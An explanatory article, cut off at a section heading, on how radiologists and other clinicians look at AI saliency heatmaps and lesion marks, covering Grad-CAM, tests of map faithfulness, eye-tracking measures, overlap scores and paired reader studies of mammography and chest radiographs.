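# How clinicians look at saliency heatmaps and visual explanations from medical AI

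## Heatmaps, overlays and the measurement of gaze

Medical AI systems that interpret images often show clinicians where they found something as well as what they found. The display may be a coloured patch, a box, an outline or a labelled feature, on the clinical image or beside it. Researchers use eye trackers to study how clinicians look at the screen once the mark appears, and whether the mark helps them tell good AI advice from bad.

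A chest radiograph might show a nodule about a centimetre wide in the upper right lung and a second, fainter nodule behind the heart. The AI software labels the image "lung nodule" and colours a region of the upper right lung red, shading through yellow to blue, but leaves the second nodule unmarked. The radiologist will probably look at the red patch early, since it is the only coloured area in a grey image, but what they do next is harder to predict. One radiologist might examine the tissue under the patch, decide that it contains a real nodule, and then search the rest of the chest as usual. Another might glance at the patch, accept it as the finding and close the case without reporting the second nodule. Because both agree with the AI about the upper nodule, their answers on that nodule can't distinguish them, but their eye movements might.

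### What appears on the screen

An overlay is any mark that an AI adds to the clinical image. A saliency heatmap is a coloured map of how strongly each part of the image influenced the model's output. Many heatmaps are calculated from gradients, which measure how much the model's score would change if part of the image, or of the network's internal representation of it, changed slightly.

A box usually comes from a detector, a model trained on images in which experts have already drawn boxes around the lesions. The box is the detector's direct output about where a lesion is. A heatmap normally comes from a classifier, which learns from one label per image ("pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax") and is given no locations. The heatmap is worked out afterwards, as a by-product of the classifier's decision about what the image contains. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*,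 Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the appeal of heatmaps in medicine to not needing expert outlines, which are slow and expensive to obtain.

Some products attach a score to a region, such as a suspicion of 72 out of 100 next to a density in the breast. Others mark a feature and name it in text, such as an outline around part of a mole with the words "irregular pigment network". Heatmaps and marked features are both visual explanations, which are displays meant to show what in the image supports the AI's output. A box or score alone gives a location or a level of suspicion, but no reason for it. Results about one kind of display may not carry over to another, since a heatmap tints the tissue that the reader has to judge, while a box leaves it visible.

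### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The best-known method is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced for everyday photographs. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, Müller (2024) reported that Grad-CAM had been cited more than 20,000 times.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which classify an image by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are small grids with high values wherever a particular pattern is present. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to matter for a diagnosis and the grid still shows roughly where they are in the image.

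Write $y^c$ for the network's score for a class $c$, say "nodule", before it converts scores into probabilities. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The gradient of $y^c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is the amount by which the nodule score would rise for a small rise in that cell. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map, which gives each feature map a single weight:

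$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and keeps only the positive part (the function ReLU turns every negative number into zero):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.25. In a cell where their values are 4 and 2, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and the cell stays in the heatmap. In a cell where their values are 0 and 4, the sum is −1, and the cell is left blank. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these probably support some other class. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less well. But the step also means that a clinician can't tell a region that lowered the pneumonia score from one that had no effect on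 it, because both are blank.

Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells, and then converts the values into colours. It commonly rescales each map to its own maximum, which makes the hottest spot as red in a doubtful case as in a clear one, so the colour does not show how probable the finding is.

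The enlargement also makes the patches diffuse. Saporta and colleagues describe the usual heatmap in chest radiography as a 14 × 14 grid stretched over an image of about 2000 × 2000 pixels, so each cell covers about 143 pixels in each direction. If the image spans 42 cm of the patient, each cell is a square 3 cm on a side, and a nodule 1 cm across fills less than a tenth of it. Even in the best case, when only the correct cell is active, interpolation spreads its colour out to the centres of the neighbouring cells. The patch on the screen is then 6 cm wide and covers about 36 square centimetres, some 45 times the area of the nodule, which the reader still has to find within it.

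Real maps largely fit this arithmetic. Saporta and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn for ten findings on chest radiographs. The maps were often too large, ignored anatomical boundaries, and merged separate lesions into one area. On average, their overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter worse than that of a second group of radiologists, and the gap was widest for lung lesions. However, the maps overlapped the reference better than the second group did on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (airspace filled with fluid or other material). The maps located larger findings more accurately, and more elongated or irregular ones less accurately.

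### What a heatmap is evidence of

A heatmap shows what influenced the model, which may not be the lesion. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a news account of the published version of the Saporta study, describes this as a potential benefit because a physician could notice that the model depends on an irrelevant spot. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A heatmap with its red centre on the tube would correctly show what the model relied on, even though the tube is a poor basis for the diagnosis.

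A heatmap may highlight the wrong area because the model used the wrong evidence, because the map misrepresents the evidence the model used, or both. Saporta and colleagues conclude that poor location alone cannot distinguish these cases. In their data, the classifier was very accurate for support devices such as tubes and lines (an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect), yet the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the device in only about 36% of cases. A clinician looking at a single image and its heatmap has even less information than the researchers had for identifying the cause.

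Researchers therefore test whether a map is faithful, meaning that it depends on the model it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test in which they damaged the model and checked whether the map changed. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp and convincing pictures, and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model, which shows that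 a map can look sensible while carrying almost no information about the model's decision.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest radiographs. They checked whether each method's map locates the abnormality, whether it changes when the network's weights are randomized, whether it stays similar when the same network is retrained, and whether it stays similar when a different network is used. Every method failed at least one of these four tests. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), they scored location with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a map covers the whole abnormality and nothing else. The eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained directly on outlines of the abnormality scored 0.404. An average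 of all the training and validation outlines, used unchanged for every patient, scored 0.142, as good as or better than most of the saliency methods.

XRAI located abnormalities best but failed the random-weights test, so a map can locate an abnormality accurately without being faithful to the model. Grad-CAM passed that test here too. But when Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice for pneumothorax, the two sets of Grad-CAM maps had a similarity below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical. If a hospital replaced its model with an equally accurate one, its radiologists could see the red patch in a different place.

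Guided Backpropagation failed the random-weights test in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments but passed it in Arun and colleagues', which used a different pass mark. Arun and colleagues required only that the scrambled network's map differ from the original as much as two different patients' maps differ from each other. The test is still used on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a classifier that processes the picture as patches, and reports low similarity after randomisation. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because it shows that the map depends on the model but not whether the map represents the model's reasons correctly.

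Saliency maps can show users where an AI is attending but not what it does with the information, Müller writes, drawing on earlier work. This is true even of a perfectly faithful map. Red over a nodule could mean that the model responded to a ragged edge, to density, or to a rib crossing the spot. Müller also found that automated scores of map quality, whether for faithfulness or for similarity to areas that people select, usually don't match how well people perform with the maps. Researchers therefore have to observe clinicians to learn how a map affects them.

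### What an eye tracker records

A typical eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and films the pupil and the reflection from the cornea. The reader first looks at a few known points so the software can match the camera image to positions on the screen. The software then estimates the point of gaze from a few dozen to a thousand or more times a second, depending on the device.

Software then groups these samples into fixations and saccades. Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues (2024), in *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning*, a review of eye tracking in medical image analysis, describe a fixation as gaze held on one location, during which the brain can take in detail, and a saccade as a rapid shift of gaze from one point to another. The sequence of fixations and saccades is the scan path. Most of the 31 articles in the review use clinicians' gaze to train or improve models, often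 with one to five readers. Other studies use the same kind of recordings to examine how a model's output affects the clinician's gaze.

To turn a scan path into numbers, a researcher draws areas of interest on the screen. The radiograph with two nodules might have separate areas around each nodule, the heatmap and the written AI result. Suppose gaze first lands on the upper nodule 1.2 seconds after the image appears, stays for 0.4 seconds, leaves, and later returns for 0.9 seconds. The time to first fixation is 1.2 seconds, and the dwell time, the total of all visits, is 1.3 seconds.

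Coverage is the share of the relevant image area that gaze passes over. Sharp vision extends slightly beyond the point of gaze, so researchers include a margin around it, and the width of that margin affects the result. Coverage can be low even for competent readers. Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues tracked experienced radiologists searching chest CT scans for nodules without AI marks. The radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung tissue on average, in 3 minutes and 16 seconds, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Low coverage with an AI display therefore means little unless researchers compare it with coverage by the same kind of reader, on the same kind of image, without the display.

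A gaze transition is a move from one area of interest to another, for example from the AI result back to the image. Frequent transitions suggest that the reader is comparing the two. Counting transitions works well when the heatmap is beside the radiograph. When the heatmap is overlaid on the radiograph, an eye tracker cannot show whether the reader is studying the colour or the lung beneath it, because both are in the same place on the screen.

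### Three ways to miss a lesion

Researchers have used gaze to explain diagnostic errors since 1978, when Harold Kundel and colleagues published work on chest radiographs that Moradizeyveh and colleagues treat as the beginning of the field. Gaze studies of this kind led to a four-step account of nodule detection: orientation, search, recognition and decision. According to Health Imaging's report on Rubin's study, researchers assume that orientation does not go wrong, so errors can occur in search, recognition or decision.

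In a search error, the reader's gaze never comes near the lesion. With the example radiograph, the radiologist searches both lungs but never looks at the heart shadow, and so misses the nodule behind it. In a recognition error, the reader's gaze crosses the nodule, perhaps for a third of a second, but the reader does not distinguish it from its surroundings. In a decision error, the reader looks at the nodule for longer and may return to it, but mistakes it for a blood vessel seen end-on and reports a normal chest. Dwell time separates recognition errors from decision errors, with the boundary often set at about one second. This boundary is a convention, and a reader who took 0.9 seconds to consider and reject a nodule would be wrongly classified as having made a recognition error.

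Kundel and colleagues found that readers had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed. Similarly, Rubin's CT readers each reported only some of the nodules that had come within their gaze, from 47 of 100 to 103 of 124, according to Diagnostic Imaging. This limits how much an overlay can help by drawing the eye to a nodule. A mark on a nodule behind the heart could prevent a search error, but it would do much less for a radiologist who had already inspected the nodule and taken it for a vessel, unless it also changed the radiologist's judgement.

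The same findings are the best reason for caution with every gaze measure, because a fixation shows where readers looked but not what they understood. In a comparison of radiologists with medical students, which Diagnostic Imaging also covered, the radiologists fixated longer on nodules they did not report than on healthy lung tissue, which suggests they detected the nodules unconsciously. The students showed no such difference. A long dwell can thus reflect careful checking, doubt, confusion or a response that the reader never reports, while a short one can reflect either neglect or an expert's quick recognition.

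### Guidance or substitution

The two radiologists at the start illustrate two hypotheses about AI displays. The guidance hypothesis is that the display leads the reader's eye to relevant evidence, which the reader then inspects along with the rest of the image. The substitution hypothesis is that the reader relies on the display instead of inspecting the image. The two hypotheses predict different patterns of gaze and errors.

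| | If the display guides | If the display substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Marked lesion | Gaze arrives sooner and stays long enough to judge it | Gaze may arrive sooner but gives it only a brief look |
| Rest of the image | Readers still search it | Coverage falls |
| Unmarked lesion | Readers find it as often as they would without AI | Readers miss it more often |
| Wrong mark | Readers inspect it and reject it | Readers accept it |

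A shorter time to first fixation on the marked lesion is easy to measure and seems like an improvement, but it is consistent with both columns. A fall in coverage is more informative but still ambiguous, since a reader might skip areas that never held anything of interest. The last two rows matter most, and filling them in requires cases in which the AI is wrong, either because it left a lesion unmarked or because it marked something harmless.

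Those rows need a measure of the decision as well as of gaze. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice. Automation bias is the broader tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for or weighing other evidence. It can lead to overreliance, but overreliance can also occur when a reader inspects a wrong mark at length and is still persuaded by it.

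Overall accuracy can hide whether a reader catches the AI's errors. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a reader who accepts every answer gets 90 cases right and catches none of the errors. A reader who rejects all ten wrong answers, but also rejects ten right ones, gets 90 cases right as well. The distinction between correct and incorrect AI answers matters in practice. In tasks where people had to judge the image itself, Müller found that the benefits of saliency maps were usually confined to cases in which the AI was correct.

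## Whether heatmaps mark the places clinicians look at

A clinician who uses a heatmap to check a model compares the coloured areas with the places they would have examined themselves. Researchers have measured how often the two coincide by comparing heatmaps with the gaze or hand-drawn outlines of clinicians who had not seen them. A close match means that the model and the clinicians single out the same places, but it doesn't show whether seeing the heatmap would help a clinician.

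### Scoring the overlap

An outline encloses the disease, while gaze covers everything the clinician inspected, including healthy tissue. To turn gaze into a map, researchers place a blurred spot at each fixation, make it stronger for longer fixations, and add up the spots. They can compare the AI's heatmap with the gaze map or the outline, but the result depends heavily on the measure they choose.

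Suppose an image has 16 cells, and a radiologist outlines a lesion that covers two of them. The heatmap has values of 5 and 1 in those two cells. Outside the lesion it has one cell at 4, two at 3, four at 1 and zeros everywhere else, so its total weight is 20. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of this total that falls inside the reference region. If $R_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ and $G$ is the reference region, then

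$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p} = \frac{5 + 1}{20} = 0.30$$

Three other common measures give different results for the same map:

| Measure | How it works | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Checks whether the hottest point lies inside the outline, and counts the share of images where it does | A hit |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Takes as many of the hottest cells as the outline contains (here two) and counts the share inside it | 1/2 = 0.50 |
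| Intersection over union | Keeps only the cells above a threshold (here 3 or more), then divides the area shared with the outline by the area that either one covers | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Relevance mass accuracy also depends on the size of the lesion. A map with the same value everywhere would score 2/16, or 0.125, in this example, and 0.5 if the lesion filled half the image.

The choice of measure affects published results. In an example from Saporta and colleagues, a map for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) counted as a hit even though its intersection over union was only 0.078. Their Grad-CAM maps for consolidation scored 56% higher than the second group of radiologists on intersection over union, but the maps did not significantly beat the radiologists on hit rate for any of the ten findings. The main scores also leave out the model's mistakes, because they cover only images where the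 model correctly detected the finding. The maps were more accurate when the model was more confident, so clinicians can expect the worst maps in cases where the model is least confident.

The score also depends on who drew the outline. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, built a classifier for a group of inherited muscle diseases that radiologists assess on MRI. A senior radiologist outlined the affected areas in five images, and seven other radiologists marked the same images. For one image, 80% of the heatmap's weight fell inside the senior radiologist's outline, but the figure ranged from 0% to 84% for the other seven radiologists' markings.

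Averaged over the five images, the heatmap had a rank accuracy of 0.39 against the senior radiologist's outlines, better than five of the seven radiologists. But its mass accuracy was only 0.30, while theirs ranged from 0.48 to 0.97. One radiologist had a mass accuracy of 0.97 and a rank accuracy of 0.25, as you would expect from someone who correctly marked a small part of the diseased muscle. The rank scores therefore don't show that the heatmap located disease better than most of the radiologists.

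### Correcting for where everyone looks

Another problem with comparing heatmaps to gaze is that radiologists look at the lungs and heart on almost every chest radiograph, whatever is wrong with the patient. A map that colours the middle of the chest will match their gaze even if it has nothing to do with the particular image.

In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) made what they believed was the first quantitative comparison of heatmaps and gaze on chest radiographs. They used gaze recordings from five radiologists who had each read the same 91 radiographs while dictating reports, without seeing a heatmap. They trained classifiers for 14 labels and produced Grad-CAM maps from them. Some of the classifiers had attention gates, layers that learn a mask giving more weight to some parts of the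 image than to others. These masks, called attention maps, served as a second kind of heatmap.

As a baseline, the researchers correlated each radiologist's gaze map with the average map of the other four, and the mean correlation was 0.632. When they replaced the radiologist's map with a plain outline around the lungs and heart, the correlation was 0.637. By this measure, an outline with no information about disease predicts where radiologists look as well as another radiologist's gaze map does.

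A shuffled metric corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that a map would get from matching everyone's usual gaze:

$$\text{shuffled correlation} = r(\text{map},\ \text{gaze on this image}) - r(\text{map},\ \text{average gaze on all images})$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues first aligned the average gaze map with the position of the lungs and heart in each radiograph. They report the first and last columns of numbers below, and the middle column is the difference between them.

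| Compared with radiologists' gaze | Correlation with gaze on this image | Correlation with average gaze | Shuffled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.028 |
| Outline of lungs and heart | 0.637 | 0.824 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, no attention gates | 0.437 | 0.504 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.029 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two Grad-CAM maps and shows that nearly all the agreement between radiologists came from looking at the same parts of every chest. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as other radiologists' gaze does. This is true of the shuffled correlation, but both values are barely above zero, so agreement between radiologists is a very weak baseline on this measure.

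The tie also disappears on the other shuffled measure, which is how often a map has a higher value at a place where radiologists looked on the image than at a place drawn from their average gaze. Chance is 0.5. The radiologists scored 0.558 against one another, and the best heatmap scored 0.529. On the 17 normal radiographs, the heatmap scored 0.497, no better than chance, while the radiologists scored 0.532.

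The map that matched best averaged the Grad-CAM maps for all 14 labels, including diseases the model considered absent. When the researchers averaged only the maps for diseases the model had detected, which is closer to what a clinician would see, the shuffled correlation fell from 0.029 to −0.002. They suggest that the full average did better because radiologists have to search for every abnormality, including those a patient doesn't have. If so, the map that best matches where radiologists look is a poor guide to what the model found.

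Shared viewing habits also complicate more recent figures. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), which introduces a model trained on radiologists' gaze, compares the gaze paths of five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest radiographs. The average correlations were 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. Radiologists who follow the same routine on every image would agree to some extent whatever the image contained. Still, the disease seemed to affect where they looked. They examined both lungs throughout when assessing lung opacity, but concentrated on the tops and edges of the lungs for pneumothorax, which typically appears there.

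### Accurate models that rely on other regions

When a heatmap disagrees with expert gaze, the model may be using poor evidence or good evidence that experts ignore. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) found very little agreement between heatmaps and expert gaze in a task where both the experts and the model did well. They tracked the gaze of 22 genetics clinicians and 22 non-clinicians who viewed 16 photographs of faces for seven seconds each. Ten of the faces belonged to people with genetic conditions such as Down syndrome. The participants saw only the photographs and had to decide whether each person had a genetic condition and, if so, which one.

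The researchers made the heatmaps by occlusion, blanking out one small square of the photograph at a time and measuring how far the classifier's probability for the correct condition fell. They trimmed the resulting map to cover the same area as the clinicians' gaze map, about 7% of the face. Since nearly everyone looks at the eyes, nose and mouth, they also subtracted each group's average gaze pattern, which serves the same purpose as a shuffled metric.

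The average gaze of clinicians who answered correctly overlapped much more with that of successful non-clinicians than with the classifier's heatmap. The intersection over union was 0.47 with the non-clinicians and 0.15 with the heatmap, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first covers all 16 faces and the second only nine. An overlap of 0.15 is still above the roughly 0.04 expected from two randomly placed patches that each cover 7% of the face.

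The classifier still made no errors in separating affected from unaffected faces, while the clinicians were right 85.6% of the time. Duong and colleagues say that the difference in attention does not make either one superior. Sixteen photographs are too few to tell whether the classifier had found real facial signs that clinicians neglect or something incidental in the pictures. The researchers also point out that the gaze maps may mislead, because an expert can recognise the decisive feature at once and then spend longer on less obvious ones.

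The muscle MRI classifier was also very accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.997, even though on average only 30% of its heatmap's weight fell on the areas the senior radiologist had outlined. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues argue, drawing on earlier work, that human markings should not be treated as the standard for a correct explanation, because a model may reach its answer differently from a radiologist.

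They therefore tested whether the map was faithful to the model. They blurred the image step by step, starting with either the areas the map ranked highest or those it ranked lowest, and recorded the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, blurring the top-ranked areas first should lower confidence far more. The difference can range from −1 to 1, and for the muscle images it averaged 0.002. The map failed to show what the model relied on, as well as where the disease was, so its low overlap is not evidence that the model had found valid cues unknown to radiologists.

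In a written survey about the five maps, the seven radiologists complained of colour outside the relevant muscles, incomplete coverage and highlights that were too general. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two said they tended to distrust it. The classifier was very accurate, so these responses suggest that a poor explanation can make users lose confidence in a good model. But no comparison group saw the model's answers without the maps, so the researchers could not measure how much of the distrust the maps had caused.

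### Maps trained to match expert gaze

Other researchers have tried to produce agreement by training models on gaze data. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) presents such a model for chest radiographs and reports that its predicted heatmaps consistently align with radiologists' gaze. Because the model was trained on gaze, this agreement shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the model and the radiologists independently relied on the same parts of the image.

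Most methods of this kind reduce gaze to a static map. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) argues that this discards the order in which radiologists gather and compare evidence, and proposes a model that learns from the sequence instead. A radiologist who looks straight at a suspicious spot could produce the same gaze map as one who reaches it only after searching both lungs.

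A heatmap that matched expert gaze perfectly might still not be useful. It might help a trainee who doesn't know where to look, but it would add little for readers who were going to look at the marked places anyway. It also couldn't show what the experts overlooked. In the radiograph with a second nodule behind the heart, a heatmap that marked this nodule would match the gaze of readers who missed it less well than a heatmap that left it out.

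Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Annotator*, tested a gaze-trained heatmap with clinicians. Their system helps ophthalmology residents diagnose wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. The residents read optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. To train the model, the researchers recorded the gaze of eight retina specialists on 138 images and minimised a loss with two parts:

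$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{gaze}}$$

The first part penalises wrong diagnoses, and the second penalises differences between the model's attention map and the specialists' gaze. A larger $\alpha$ makes the map match the gaze more closely. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, accuracy on single images rose from 86.1% to 88.4%. However, two of the five values of $\alpha$ the researchers tried reduced accuracy to about 84%, so the evidence that gaze improved the model's diagnoses is weak.

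Ten residents then read 15 eyes without the heatmap, 15 with it and 15 more without it. The heatmap was a semi-transparent coloured layer over the scan, and the residents could switch it on and off with a right-click. An eye tracker recorded their gaze during this test.

The heatmap made no statistically significant difference to the residents' accuracy, which was 93% before and 89% with it, or to their time per eye, which was 20.0 seconds before and 18.9 with it. Their gaze moved slightly further from the areas the heatmap marked. Li and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two maps are identical and rises as they differ more. The divergence was 3.00 before the heatmap, 3.17 with it and 3.28 afterwards, and both later values were significantly higher than the first.

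How the residents used the display may explain this. They tended to read the plain scan first and turn on the heatmap only after forming an impression, so the figure for the middle block includes gaze recorded while the heatmap was off. When the heatmap was diffuse, they switched it off to "kill the noise", as one resident put it. Residents asked instead for two or three precise points, with the reason for each. A participant in a later test of the system complained, "The hotspot look abnormal, I already know this."

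In the final block, without the heatmap, the residents took 14.4 seconds per eye, 28% less than at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the residents had learned where to look. The gaze data fit this poorly, because the residents' gaze was further from the heatmap in this block than in any earlier one. Practice is a simpler explanation, since everyone completed the blocks in the same order. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

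In the later test, eight residents received the heatmap and an AI-drafted list of findings that they could edit. Correct diagnoses per minute rose from 3.40 to 4.76. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination because neither aid had sped up reading by itself, although only four residents had tried the text alone. But the drafted text could account for all the time saved, since the residents spent 4.8 seconds less per eye editing their comments and only 3.9 seconds less per eye overall. The distance between the residents' gaze and the heatmap did not change significantly, and the researchers accept that the residents may have worked mainly from the text.

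## Radiologists and dentists reading images with and without AI marks

In Li and colleagues' test, the residents read different eyes with and without the heatmap, so a difference in results could come from some eyes being harder to read. In a paired reader study, the same clinicians read the same images twice, once with the AI display and once without it, which rules out differences between the images.

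### What a paired reader study controls

Suppose one radiologist usually spends 5 seconds on a chest radiograph and another spends 15. If researchers gave the AI only to the fast reader, it would seem to save 10 seconds per image even if it had no effect. A paired study instead compares each radiologist's times with and without the AI. If the fast reader takes 6 seconds with the AI and the slow one takes 18, both have slowed down by a fifth, and their usual difference in speed doesn't affect the comparison. Each radiologist also reads the same images both times, so a faint nodule is equally faint in both readings.

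When every reader sees every image twice, once with the AI and once without it, readers may remember a case, and they will be more used to the task and the software the second time. Researchers usually leave a washout period of two weeks or more between the sessions so that memories of the images fade, but this does little to reduce the effect of practice. To account for practice, they usually have half the readers start with the AI and half without it. If everyone starts with the same condition, researchers can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the order.

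Studies also differ in when the marks appear. A concurrent display shows them as soon as the image opens, while a second-reader display holds them back until the clinician has searched the image unaided. On the radiograph with two nodules, a concurrent mark on the upper nodule would be there before the radiologist had looked at anything. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, point out that a second-reader display leaves room for the radiologist's habitual search, whereas a concurrent one may change the search from the start. (CAD stands for computer-aided detection, the older name for software that marks suspected lesions.)

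### Mammograms with markers on request

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) asked 12 breast-screening radiologists to read the mammograms of 150 women with and without AI support. Half the women had breast cancer. The radiologists came from 10 institutions and had 4 to 32 years of experience.

The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, put each examination into a risk category and scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100, where 100 means the highest likelihood of cancer. In the examples reproduced in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a circle marks a soft-tissue lesion, a diamond marks calcifications, and the score appears in coloured numbers. Transpara showed no heatmap and gave no reasons for its scores. The risk category for the whole examination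 was available early, but the region markers appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button.

The radiologists were more accurate with the AI, and the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This area is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is less clear that their decisions improved. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers caught, rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, or 50 more correct readings out of 900, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 89.0% to 91.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

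Average reading time hardly changed, at 29.4 seconds without the AI and 30.8 with it. With the AI, the radiologists fixated on the lesion for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) and covered less of the breast (9.5%, down from 11.1%). Gommers and colleagues counted an area as covered if it was within 2.5 degrees of a fixation.

The radiologists first fixated on the lesion after 3.4 seconds without the AI and 3.8 seconds with it, with no clear difference between the two. Gommers and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, suggest that the radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the flagged regions only after clicking for the markers. *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus*, a trade summary of the same research, adds that they looked over more of the breast before switching the markers on than afterwards. The markers seem to have guided the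 radiologists late in the reading, after some independent search.

The AI's risk category probably affected how thoroughly the radiologists searched. According to the trade summary, they spent less time on examinations the AI called low risk and more on those it called medium or high risk, so the average reading time barely changed. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that a low score likely reassured the radiologists and a high one prompted a more careful second look. A radiologist who searches less carefully after a low score is relying on the AI's assessment of the whole image, even if the AI has marked nothing on it.

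*The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a scoping review of eye tracking in lung cancer detection, reports a strong association between coverage and correct detections. In the mammography study, however, coverage fell and accuracy rose. The two findings are compatible if the AI was usually right, because readers lose little by skipping tissue that it has correctly left unmarked. This AI was very accurate. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School observed that it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. He took this to mean that they could have trusted it more.

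The harm from lower coverage would be missed cancers among the few that the AI left unmarked, and an average over 150 examinations would barely reflect them. The trade summary reports no significant change in search, recognition or decision errors, so we can't conclude that the extra second spent looking at the lesion prevented any one kind of miss. Testing how readers handle unmarked cancers requires an experiment that deliberately includes many of them, like the one described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

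Cancer was also far more common in the experiment than in ordinary screening. Half the women in the experiment had cancer, whereas Dutch screening found cancer in 0.72% of participants in 2024, according to Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026). In ordinary screening, nearly all women are healthy and most would get a low score, so the reassurance that shortened some readings in the experiment could affect most readings. According to Hall, Wolfe noted that readers already miss more cancers when cancers are rare. A test set with 50% cancers cannot show whether hundreds of low-risk scores in a row would make this better or worse.

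### Chest radiographs with boxes from the start

Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists, with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, read 180 chest radiographs from a public dataset. Of these, 120 showed a single nodule or mass and 60 showed neither. The concurrent AI display was a plain box on the radiograph, visible from the start, with no score or heatmap.

The researchers simulated the AI's boxes so that they could fix the error rate exactly. They took the correct boxes from the dataset's expert annotations, and a radiologist placed the wrong ones by hand on structures that readers often mistake for lesions, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows. Of the 120 images with a lesion, 96 had a box on the lesion, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box in the wrong place. Of the 60 images without a lesion, 48 had no box and 12 had a wrong one. The simulated AI therefore had a sensitivity and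 a specificity of 80% each. The researchers told the readers these figures, but presented the boxes as the output of a real AI.

The main gaze analysis covers only the 96 images with a correctly boxed lesion. With the boxes on, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, and their lung coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points. Matsumoto and colleagues call this pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly". Only about a quarter of the extra time went to the lesion.

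These results appear to match what the guidance hypothesis predicts. The radiologists looked at the marked lesion early and for longer, and they also paid more attention to the rest of the lung. All three found more of the correctly boxed lesions. But coverage changed in the opposite direction from the mammography study, and the reasons for this affect how much we can conclude from the result.

### Why coverage fell in one study and rose in the other

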